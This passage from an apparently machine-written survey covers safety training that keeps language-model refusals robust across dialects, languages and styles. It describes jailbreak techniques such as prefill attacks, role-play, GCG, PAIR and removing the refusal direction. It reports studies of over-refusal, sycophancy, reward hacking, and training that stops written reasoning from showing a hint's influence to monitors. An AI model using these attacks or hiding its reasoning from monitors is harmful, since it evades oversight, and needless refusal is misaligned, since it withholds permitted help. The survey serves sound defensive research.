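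A model that ignored dialect would have a d of zero. When the model rated tweets separately, as it had in training, d moved closer to zero for half of the traits and further from it for others. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but according to its results section, the gap grew for both. When the model rated the two versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

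This result is discouraging for style variants because most of the benefit disappeared when only the format of the task changed. The dialect and the kind of tweet were the same as in the training data. But this was a single trial on one small model with about 1,600 training pairs, and it measured trait ratings, which may respond to training differently from refusals.

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Singlish, Singapore's local variety of English. They started with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, which had no explicit safety training. Their 25,000 training examples put Singlish posts from online forums into conversational prompts, and GPT-4o wrote refusals for the half that were harmful. On new prompts from the same source, supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for harmful requests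 from 9.3% to 98.5%, while over-refusal rose only from 0.2% to 1.2%.

The harmless Singlish prompts seem to have kept over-refusal low. Lim and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They had such pairs only for harmful prompts. The model refused 69.4% of harmless requests after DPO alone and 24.0% after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. A related method needs only a label of good or bad for each response, so it could use the harmless prompts too. When they applied this method after supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 1.0% of harmless requests if its training included the harmless prompts and 30.6% if it didn't.

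The training also reduced toxicity outside Singlish. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the share of toxic responses fell from 19.5% to 9.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Lim and colleagues did not train a second model on the same number of standard English examples, so the improvement may come from safety training in general. Their headline claim of a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity is too strong, because toxic responses to harmful prompts fell by 83% in their best model, from 50.5% to 8.7%. The 99% appears to be the drop in harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse.

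Researchers have tested very little dialect-specific safety training. The Singlish study covers one variety and one base model, and the tweet trial does not measure refusals. *TWGuard* (2026) adapts a safety filter to the language and culture of Taiwan and reports that existing multilingual filters miss local nuances, but a filter labels text rather than answering users. None of these studies trains a chatbot to refuse in several dialects and then tests it in another, which would be the most informative new-style test for dialect.

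### Templates, slots and local details

Translation has had much more attention. MSafeTemp, a dataset by Neuwinger and colleagues, varies both the language of a request and its local details. Their program replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled slots. For example, "How do I make a forged hygiene certificate for my café?" could become "How do I make a [forged document] for my café?" A language model then translates this harmless template and writes two paraphrases in each language, which gives three templates per request. A separate judge model checks the results.

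The program then fills the slots in three ways:

- **Generic harmful fills** restore the original intent, for instance with "forged fire safety certificate". Each template gets up to five.
- **Local harmful fills** use real names from the culture concerned. A Swahili version might ask for a forged certificate from the Kenya Bureau of Standards. The names come from a "cultural card", a list of local groups, institutions and events that a language model compiles for each language.
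- **Harmless fills**, such as "seasonal menu", produce a request with the same frame and an innocent purpose.

Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages for training and held-out tests. A separate test set has 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, all made from 200 HarmBench requests. Much of this variety comes from filling slots in templates. The harmful prompts contain over 2.8 million distinct fills, but each request has only three templates per language. The dataset therefore varies the language and subject of a request much more than its genre or register.

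The table gives results on the HarmBench prompts for some of the surveyed models. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. The translated and localized columns are averages across languages.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localized | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
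| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo 3.1 gave no harmful answers in English but many after translation, so an English test alone would have been badly misleading. Qwen3.5's attack success rate stayed near 0.5% throughout, so a current open model can have a low rate in many languages without refusing many harmless requests on this test. Llama 3.3 was most vulnerable in English. The comparison with English is imperfect because the translated prompts also have new fills and some have paraphrased frames. On the other test set, paraphrasing alone raised attack success for all seven models that Neuwinger and colleagues compared, by up to 3.7 points.

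Local details made most models slightly safer on average, but they also exposed different weaknesses. Neuwinger and colleagues held the wording fixed and found that, of the failures that occurred with only one of the two kinds of fill, about 45% occurred only with local names. The choice of fill mattered even without local names, and testing one fill per template would have missed roughly half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer.

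Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, reached a different conclusion about local details. They compared direct translations into African languages with versions adapted to African settings, and the adapted versions generally got more harmful answers. But adaptation also had this effect in English, where the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 3% on the original requests and 23% on the adapted ones. Akinode and colleagues note that the adapted requests are richer and not strictly equivalent to the originals. The change in content probably explains much of the increase.

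### Training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and ordinary instructions, and then applied DPO. The table shows the effect on models that already had some safety training. The test prompts come from HarmBench, which supplied none of the training requests.

| Model | Measure | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
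|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Attack success | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Attack success | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| | Over-refusal | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Attack success | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| | Over-refusal | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| | Over-refusal | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

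Both versions of Apertus improved on both measures but lost some mathematical ability. Olmo's attack success fell by about 19 points, but its over-refusal rose by 17, so much of its improvement may come from refusing more in general. Llama's attack success fell by 14 points and its over-refusal rose by less than one, but its score on a mathematics test dropped from 84.0 to 68.5, the largest loss among the four models. The small rise in over-refusal may be misleading, because the harmless requests used to measure it come from the same template method as the training data. On OR-Bench, a separate set of requests that sound harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of those refusals may be correct, since Neuwinger and colleagues' judge classified about 20% of OR-Bench as harmful. Even so, Llama may have learned to tell harmful from harmless requests better in the templates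 than in other wordings.

The training also helped in languages absent from the training data, with gains close to those in the 44 languages it covered. If each language counts as a style, the models passed a test on new styles. The test was easier because it used the same kind of templates as the training data, and the models may have seen the new languages in earlier training. The gains may have carried over because models represent refusal similarly across languages. The main results compare each model only with itself before training, so they do not show how much the 44 languages added beyond what the same amount of English data would have achieved.

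*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers a partial answer. Its method, which updates selected parts of a model, worked consistently better when the training data included less-used languages than when it covered only widely used ones. The benefit was small in at least one case, because Gemma 2 9B's attack success rate on a multilingual version of AdvBench was already only 1.16% after training on widely used languages alone.

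### When a model cannot write the language

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak in a language to say anything useful, harmful or not. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Hausa, a major West African language. The study gave 500 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no safety training in Hausa, and the model appeared to refuse them all. But the study counts any response that a judge model rates as safe as a refusal, including incoherent text. The judge rated the language of 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the request at all.

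Lemofouet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on Hausa translations of an English safety dataset. After training on 3,000 translations that people had corrected, the model wrote better refusals but refused 40.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.6% before training. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations, though they were less accurate, lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests to 24.5% and further improved the refusals, 45% of which were now of medium or high quality.

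Applying DPO after fine-tuning reduced over-refusal to 11.0%, but about 95% of the refusals were again of low quality. The loss that DPO minimises suggests why. For any response y, let

r(y) = log(probability of y under the new model / probability of y under the starting model)

The loss for a pair of responses is then

−log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. Only the difference between the two responses counts. The loss can fall even when the well-written refusal becomes less likely, provided that the worse response becomes less likely still, and garbled text can then take up the remaining probability. Lemofouet and colleagues similarly explain the drop in quality by the fact that DPO rewards relative preference and gives the model no reason to write fluent Hausa.

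All five versions of the model, including the untrained one, scored 100% on harmful requests. The study therefore can't show whether the training made the model safer, only how it changed over-refusal and writing quality.

The Yoruba results in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues suggest that a model that understands a language well enough to help, but has not learned to refuse in it, is more dangerous than one that barely understands it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests in English and none in Yoruba, yet its attack success rate fell from 34% to 11%. Annotators judged that it understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests. They judged that GPT-4o Mini understood 72% of them, and its attack success rate rose from 18% to 41% as its refusals fell from 47% to 1%. The comprehension scores are rough, since the annotators also judged that GPT-4o Mini understood only half of the English requests.

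Akinode and colleagues found the same problem in newer models by counting off-target answers separately from refusals. On average across 16 models, the refusal rate was 78.1% in English and 62.7% in African languages. Off-target answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while the attack success rate rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Off-target answers may become harmful as models learn a language. On Amharic requests designed for African settings, 50% of Grok-3's answers were off-target, compared with 27% of Grok-4.3's, but the attack success rate was higher for Grok-4.3 (18.4%) than for Grok-3 (13.1%).

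Model judges can also be weak in these languages. In the same study, GPT-4.1 agreed with most human annotators in 80% of Swahili cases but only 57% of Amharic cases. Neuwinger and colleagues used a model judge for all 60 languages, so their figures for less-used languages are probably less reliable than those for English.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report in *AfriGuard* that training can replace accidental failures with real refusals. They fine-tuned two small models on harmful and harmless requests in English and African languages, using local scenarios. Before training, the models often failed to help because their answers were incomplete or badly written. After training on requests and responses alone, both models wrote better and properly refused more often. The researchers also tried training the models to label each request as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm before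 responding. This helped one model but made the other's responses worse, even in English.

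## Training a model to respond consistently across wordings

Each style variant added to safety data needs a target response, and consistency training takes that target from the model itself. The developer gives the model a plain request, keeps its answer, and trains it to respond the same way to an altered version of the request. For example, if the model refuses a plain request to write a fake review, that refusal becomes the target for the same request inside a role-play. The method also applies to requests the model helps with, such as writing a thank-you note.

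This removes the need to write or label responses, although the developer still chooses the prompts and how to alter them. It also keeps the targets current. A stored set of refusals goes out of date when the developer changes the rules on what to refuse, and an older model's answers may be worse than the new model's.

Consistency training has two main forms. One matches the text of the model's answer, and the other matches its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while reading the prompt.

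### Matching the output

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed output matching to stop irrelevant hints from changing a model's reasoning. Let x be the plain prompt, x′ the altered prompt and y the answer that the model gave to x before training. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x′, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over the words y_t of the answer

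where p is the probability that the model in training gives to each word. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the answer was written for a different prompt.

In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answers a multiple-choice question about oil spills. Without a hint, it writes that a spill usually reduces the nutrients available to plants, and picks A. When the prompt includes a hint that the answer is B, it writes that oil can break down and increase the nutrients. Training uses the question with the hint as the input and the first piece of reasoning as the target. Suppose the next word in that reasoning is "reduce", and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 when the hint is present. That word adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the word adds about 0.2.

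Chua and colleagues pointed the hints at randomly chosen options, so some hints were right and the model couldn't do well by always rejecting them. They trained on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions, and measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. On new sets of questions, the increase caused by hints fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Across eight other kinds of bias, such as an irrelevant fact about one option, the average increase fell from 43 points to 27. It also fell to 38 in a control model trained on its own answers to plain questions, so further training of any kind explains some of the fall.

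Varying the wording of the hint made the training more effective. The main experiment used 64 paraphrases and reduced the other biases by 37% on average, compared with 20% when the hint had a single wording.

### Matching the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced the second form. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word in the prompt. Write h(x′) for the list at position t and layer l when the model in training reads the altered prompt, and h₀(x) for the matching list when the original model reads the plain one. The loss is

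L = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖² over positions t and layers l

Their example of a plain prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5". The altered prompt adds "A math expert usually answers (B)" before it. Both prompts end with the same question, so the program can compare their activations word by word over that part. Suppose that at one word and one layer the activations are (0.8, 0.1) for the plain prompt and (0.5, 0.5) for the altered one. The squared distance between them is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, and training pushes it towards zero. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. This training doesn't show the model an answer to the question.

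The loss resembles the first term in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theory, and the original model's fixed activations serve the same purpose as their entropy term.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could help. They copied the activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while it processed the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without this change. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

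### Jailbreaks and sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested both forms on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, with its reasoning mode off. For the jailbreak experiments, they took harmful requests from HarmBench and altered them by adding role-play instructions, inserting text before or after them, or surrounding them with long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. This left 830 to 1,330 training pairs, depending on the model.

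The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, while the prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak only sound harmful.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
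| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Averaged over the two tests of each kind, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output matching, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless prompts. After activation matching, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Using both methods gave almost the same results as output matching alone.

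The over-refusal is unsurprising, since every training pair ended in a refusal. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless pairs to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding some would help. The extent of the over-refusal is uncertain because the harmless test sets have only 86 and 105 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the average share of harmless prompts answered runs from 66.5% to 83.8% after output matching and from 81.8% to 94.2% after activation matching.

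The last row of the table gives results for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on an older model's answers. This method stopped somewhat fewer attacks than output matching but caused less over-refusal, with about 85% of harmless prompts answered on average. These results don't show that a model's own answers are better targets for refusal than another model's.

The harmful tests included both alterations the model had seen in training and ones it had not, which made them easier than a test with only unseen alterations. Irpan and colleagues report one figure for the mixture, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the unseen alterations.

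Activation matching worked much better on some models than on others. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% without reducing the share of harmless prompts the model answered. On Gemma 3 27B, it cut attack success only from 76.4% to 56.3%, while output matching cut it to 11.0%.

The two forms performed about equally well on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after output matching and 80.1% after activation matching. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0%, which left less room to improve, and reached 89.2% with output matching and 86.7% with activation matching. The model's own answers did make better targets here. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while output matching, which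 uses Gemini's own answers, left it at 89.1%.

### Why the two forms change a model differently

Irpan and colleagues found that a model can learn to give the same answers to two prompts without processing them in more similar ways. During output matching on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for the plain and altered prompts moved further apart. During activation matching, the loss on the answer text barely fell.

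Output matching specifies every word of the answer but not the internal computation that produces it, whereas activation matching constrains only how the model processes the prompt. Accordingly, Gemini tended to refuse directly after output matching, but after activation matching it gave longer explanations and more often stayed in the role the user had assigned while withholding the harmful details.

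Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared output matching with activation matching and two other methods that match internal quantities. They measured the average change that each method made to Gemma 3 4B's activations on the same 300 prompts. The three internal methods changed the activations in similar directions, while output matching changed them in an unrelated direction and, in deeper layers, a partly opposite one.

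This difference matters for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, output matching eliminated the effect of these attacks, while models trained with the internal methods learned almost nothing from the same data. The likely reason is that a language model processes text from left to right, so the attacker's words, which come after the request, can't affect the activations for the request itself. That leaves no difference for the training to remove.

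### When the plain answer is bad

Consistency training extends whatever the model already does with plain prompts to other wordings. If a model answers a plain question about faking reviews, the training will teach it to also answer when the question is written in verse or bureaucratic prose. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by discarding harmful requests that the model didn't refuse when they were plainly worded.

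Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Output and activation matching reduced reward hacking by about 50 percentage points on average. Both also reduced emergent misalignment by about 17 points. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, such as on risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave more widely. But sycophancy rose by 18.8 points after activation matching and by 10.0 points after output matching. The increase after output matching varied so much between runs that it may be due to chance.

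Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens misbehaviour that is stable across prompts and weakens misbehaviour that is brittle. Sycophancy is stable because agreeing with the user works in almost any conversation, while cheating on tests is brittle because each trick suits only a few. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the models they started with, which often gave sycophantic answers even to plain prompts. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own example, in which the plain prompt is an arithmetic problem with no opinion to agree with. Their output matching also differs from the original method. According to the paper's appendix, it compares word probabilities over the text the two prompts share instead of training on a written answer.

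The result is less worrying for finished chatbots. Across the Llama 3.1 models that Africa and Mani compared, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but left it almost unchanged in instruction-tuned versions. However, compliance with harmful requests increased. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for this, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. Most of those runs did not include refusals in the training data, so this may be the same loss of safety that Xiao and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on harmless data.

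Training for consistency in one kind of situation can also make a model worse in another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. The attack success rate on ClearHarm then rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. Training the same model on jailbreaks cut its bias towards users' suggested answers by 58%, but did not make it more resistant to jailbreaks, where attack success was 51% afterwards.

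### Cues that matter and cues that go unmentioned

When developers choose an alteration for consistency training, they decide that it should not change the answer, and they can be wrong. One of Africa and Mani's altered prompts adds "I'm willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns" to a question about emergency savings, and the training teaches the model to answer as if the user had not said so. A good financial adviser would still warn against gambling with those savings, but would take the remark into account. Changing a message's style can also change information relevant to the answer, as when a despairing message is rewritten as a calm one.

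A model may also learn to ignore more than the developer intended. Chua and colleagues tested their model on tasks where the correct response is to repeat a user's mistake exactly, and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model's general ability to follow instructions did not decline when the training data included ordinary instructions.

Output matching has a less visible side effect, which Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call obfuscation in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. The target answer comes from a prompt without the hint, so it never mentions the hint. Training on it therefore penalises any mention, whether or not the hint still affects the model's choice. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B both mentioned the hint much less often after output matching. Control models trained only on plain prompts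 kept mentioning it at about the original rate. Developers who monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble can therefore miss a hint's influence.

Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model does something. The model answers each version of a prompt many times. Let p be the share of answers to the altered prompt that show the unwanted behaviour, and p₀ the share for the plain prompt. For each answer to the altered prompt, T is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

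r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

Suppose the model picks the hinted option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. An answer that picks that option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and an answer that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Rate matching reduced the trained bias less than output matching did. On five other biases, it did as well as output matching with Llama and better with GPT-OSS, where output matching brought no average improvement. It mostly preserved how often the models mentioned the hint, although GPT-OSS mentioned the type of hint used in training less often. It needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for output matching, but the model had to answer each version 128 times.

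### From added text to style variants

Most of the changes in these experiments add something to a prompt and leave the original request intact. In one of Irpan and colleagues' jailbreaks, the user tells the model to play a boastful Quora contributor and then states the harmful request in plain English. A model can resist this by ignoring the role-play. A request in Glaswegian has no separate part to ignore, because the style changes the words of the request itself.

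Two of Chua and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. They asked their model ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, before and after training, and measured how much its answers varied in bits, where 0 means the same answer every time and 1 means an even split between two answers. The variation was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, so learning to ignore hints did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases. Training also made almost no difference to a bias that depended on the order of two options. They suggest that this was because the prompt contained no biasing text for the model to ignore.

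These were tests of transfer, and training directly on paraphrases or styles might work better. The closest evidence comes from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. Their jailbreaks rewrite the whole request, for example turning a request for a phishing script into a request for a film scene about a scammer. This resembles a change of genre, although the rewrites also add a cover story. They trained three models on 100 harmful requests and their rewrites, then tested them on rewrites of 100 other requests. Output matching reduced attack success from 32–38% to 0–4%. That is a good result on new requests, but the test rewrites used the same kind of attack as the training rewrites.

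Han and colleagues argue that output matching memorises surface forms because it trains on fixed answers. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the altered prompt at every step, and a frozen copy that sees the plain prompt scores each word. Training reduces

log p(word | altered prompt) − log p₀(word | plain prompt)

on average over the model's own answers, where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. On the ordinary tests this did about as well as output matching, with attack success of 0% or 1%. Against an attacker trained separately on each model, attack success stayed near 1%. The advantage over output matching is unclear, because different parts of the paper imply attack success rates of 5%, 13% and 87% for it.

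Activation matching has a more basic problem with style variants. Irpan and colleagues found that training became unstable when they matched activations at every position, so they matched only the ending that both prompts share. "How do I write a fake five-star review for my own café?" and its Glaswegian version share only "café?" and the marker that ends the prompt. The bureaucratic version shares only the marker. The final position can still carry information about the whole request, but these short endings provide much less training signal than an entire shared question would.

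*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) deals with real changes of style, though in safety classifiers and not chatbots. It uses self-supervised training to make classifiers respond to the meaning of a text, and its test sentences include refusals in pirate talk and archaic English. Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score for the pirate refusal differed from its score for a standard refusal by as much as 0.98. But the largest difference for "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" was 0.96, so the classifier's instability was not specific to unusual styles.

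Rate matching may suit style variants best because it needs neither shared words nor identical answers. A developer could measure how often a model gives harmful answers to plain requests and to Glaswegian ones, then train the model to bring the Glaswegian rate closer to the plain rate. The model could still reply in either variety. Imran and colleagues tested rate matching only on hints in multiple-choice questions.

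## Comparison with latent adversarial training and other representation-based methods

Developers can also try to make refusals hold however a user phrases a request by working directly on the model's activations, without writing new wordings. Most current versions of these representation-based methods go back to four papers from 2024. Two later papers report training the same models with such methods and with rewritten prompts, so the two approaches can be compared.

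### Latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) splits a model into two functions, f and g. f turns a prompt x into activations, and g turns those activations into a response. Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ.

Training alternates between two steps. The inner step leaves the model unchanged and searches for a disturbance δ of the activations that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

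δ* = the δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the usual loss. ε limits the size of the disturbance so that it can't replace the request with a different one. The program repeatedly moves the disturbance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and shortens it whenever its size exceeds ε.

The outer step keeps the disturbance fixed and adjusts the model's weights to minimise

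L(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

so that the model refuses even when its activations are disturbed. A further term makes the harmful answer less likely, and ordinary conversations in the training data help the model keep its other abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers spread through the network, and only at the positions of the prompt. In a later replication, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 inner steps for every four updates of the weights.

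As an invented example of how this could help with style, suppose that one activation measures how harmful a request seems, and that the model refuses requests that score above 2. A plain request for a fake review scores 3. The Glaswegian version scores 1.8, so the model answers it. If the inner step can change the activation by at most 1.5, it can lower the plain request's score to 1.5. Once the model has learned to refuse at 1.5, it also refuses the Glaswegian version, although the training data contained no Glaswegian. But the model still answers a version in verse that scores 0.5, because the inner step could not lower the score that far during training. It also now refuses harmless requests that score between 1.5 and 2.

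Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with disturbances to both its latent activations and its input, and compared the result with ordinary refusal training. With the disturbances, the attack success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3% when an attacker model kept rewriting the request, and from 13.5% to 6.8% for prefill attacks. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell, from 63.9% to 61.3%.

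Some prompts in ordinary language still got past the model's training. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote one by hand in which a supposed school pupil, learning about the twentieth century, asked about the history of petrol bombs and how people make them. This prompt is similar to the past-tense questions that jailbroke GPT-4o.

They also tested transfer to another language, though for a different purpose. They trained Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter books and then questioned it in Spanish. Its familiarity score fell from 0.683 to 0.038 with an ordinary unlearning method, and to 0.012 when latent perturbations were added. The effect of latent training carried over to Spanish, but the ordinary method alone achieved nearly all of the reduction.

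### Disturbing the token embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied the same idea to a model's input. A model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. If E(v_i) is the embedding of the i-th token, the inner step replaces it with E(v_i) + δ_i, where each ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε. The outer step minimises

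log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) − log p(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third keeps the model from refusing everything.

The main attraction of attacking embeddings instead of text is that it takes less computation. An earlier method, R2D2, searched for strings of text that would break the model. Text can't be changed in small steps, so a program has to try many substitutions, and a single attack took hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. Embeddings are continuous, so the program can calculate which way to change them. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that training with R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as training with embedding attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still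 gives this saving as the reason for using embeddings.

But a disturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real word, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the resulting resistance still carried over to attacks made of real text, such as optimised strings and automated rewrites. The disturbances were limited to 5% to 10% of an embedding's average size, though, so the search stays close to the original request. A sonnet with the same meaning has different words in a different order, and may be much further away.

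### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) targets the harmful answer instead of the request. Zou, Phan and colleagues train the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations, and the later layers then lack the information they need to continue that text.

Let a₀ be the original model's activations for a piece of text and a the activations of the model in training. For harmful text, the loss is

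L_harm = max(0, cos(a, a₀))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations are (3, 4), moving them to (4, −3) gives 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the loss cannot fall further. For text that the model should go on handling normally, the loss is

L_keep = ‖a − a₀‖

which is zero when nothing has changed. At step t of T, the total is

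α(1 − t/2T) × L_harm + α(t/2T) × L_keep

where α sets the overall strength. Training therefore begins with all the weight on L_harm and ends with equal weights. Activation matching pulls activations together, while circuit breakers push those for harmful text away from their old position.

For models that already refuse, Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the user's requests from the harmful examples, leaving only the answers. In principle this removes the problem of style, since the protection should start when the model begins to produce harmful text, whatever the user wrote. Tests with translated requests are encouraging, with the attack success rate falling from 19.3% to 3.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 34.1% to 7.3% for Mistral 7B. Across ten tests, with and without attacks, Llama's average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests from real conversations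 rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Circuit breakers still depend on the coverage of the training data, specifically which harms it covers. Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and found that protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime alone.

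### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a developer can switch refusals off or on with one list of numbers. To find it, the researchers take the average activations for harmful prompts at a chosen layer and position, then subtract the average for harmless prompts:

r = (average for harmful prompts) − (average for harmless prompts)

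If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), then r is (3, 0). Let r̂ be the same direction scaled to length 1, here (1, 0). Removing the direction from an activation a means computing

a′ = a − (r̂ · a) r̂

which turns (4, 2) into (0, 2). When the researchers did this at every layer and position, chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to answer them. Adding r to the activations had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests.

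Later researchers used this weakness to train models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that this training has the same two steps as latent adversarial training. The inner step needs no search, because subtracting the average activation for harmful prompts from the average for harmless ones already gives a disturbance that weakens refusals. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite that disturbance.

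Chen and colleagues object that both methods produce one disturbance at a time, which tends to lead to the same few kinds of harmful answer. Real attacks also lead to role-play, code or answers in other languages. Their own method learns several disturbances together. It puts the average change that each disturbance causes in a deeper layer into a column of a table, then maximises the table's nuclear norm, which grows when the changes are larger and when they point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful answers during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards. However, the search starts from simple, direct requests, so the method varies what happens inside the model without adding new wordings.

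### Prompt variants compared with disturbances

Hu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They argued that adversarial training neglects the coverage of real prompts. They used a diffusion language model to generate 1,600 training prompts, 16 for each of 100 harmful behaviours. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B to refuse these prompts unchanged, and another to refuse them while a search perturbed their embeddings. They also included MixAT, an earlier method from *MIXAT* (2025) that combines rewritten prompts with perturbations.

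They tested every model on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, using five attacks:

- GCG adds a string of text that a program has optimised against the model.
- PAIR has another language model revise the request for up to 20 rounds.
- Random perturbation makes 1,000 versions with scrambled words, odd capitals and altered characters.
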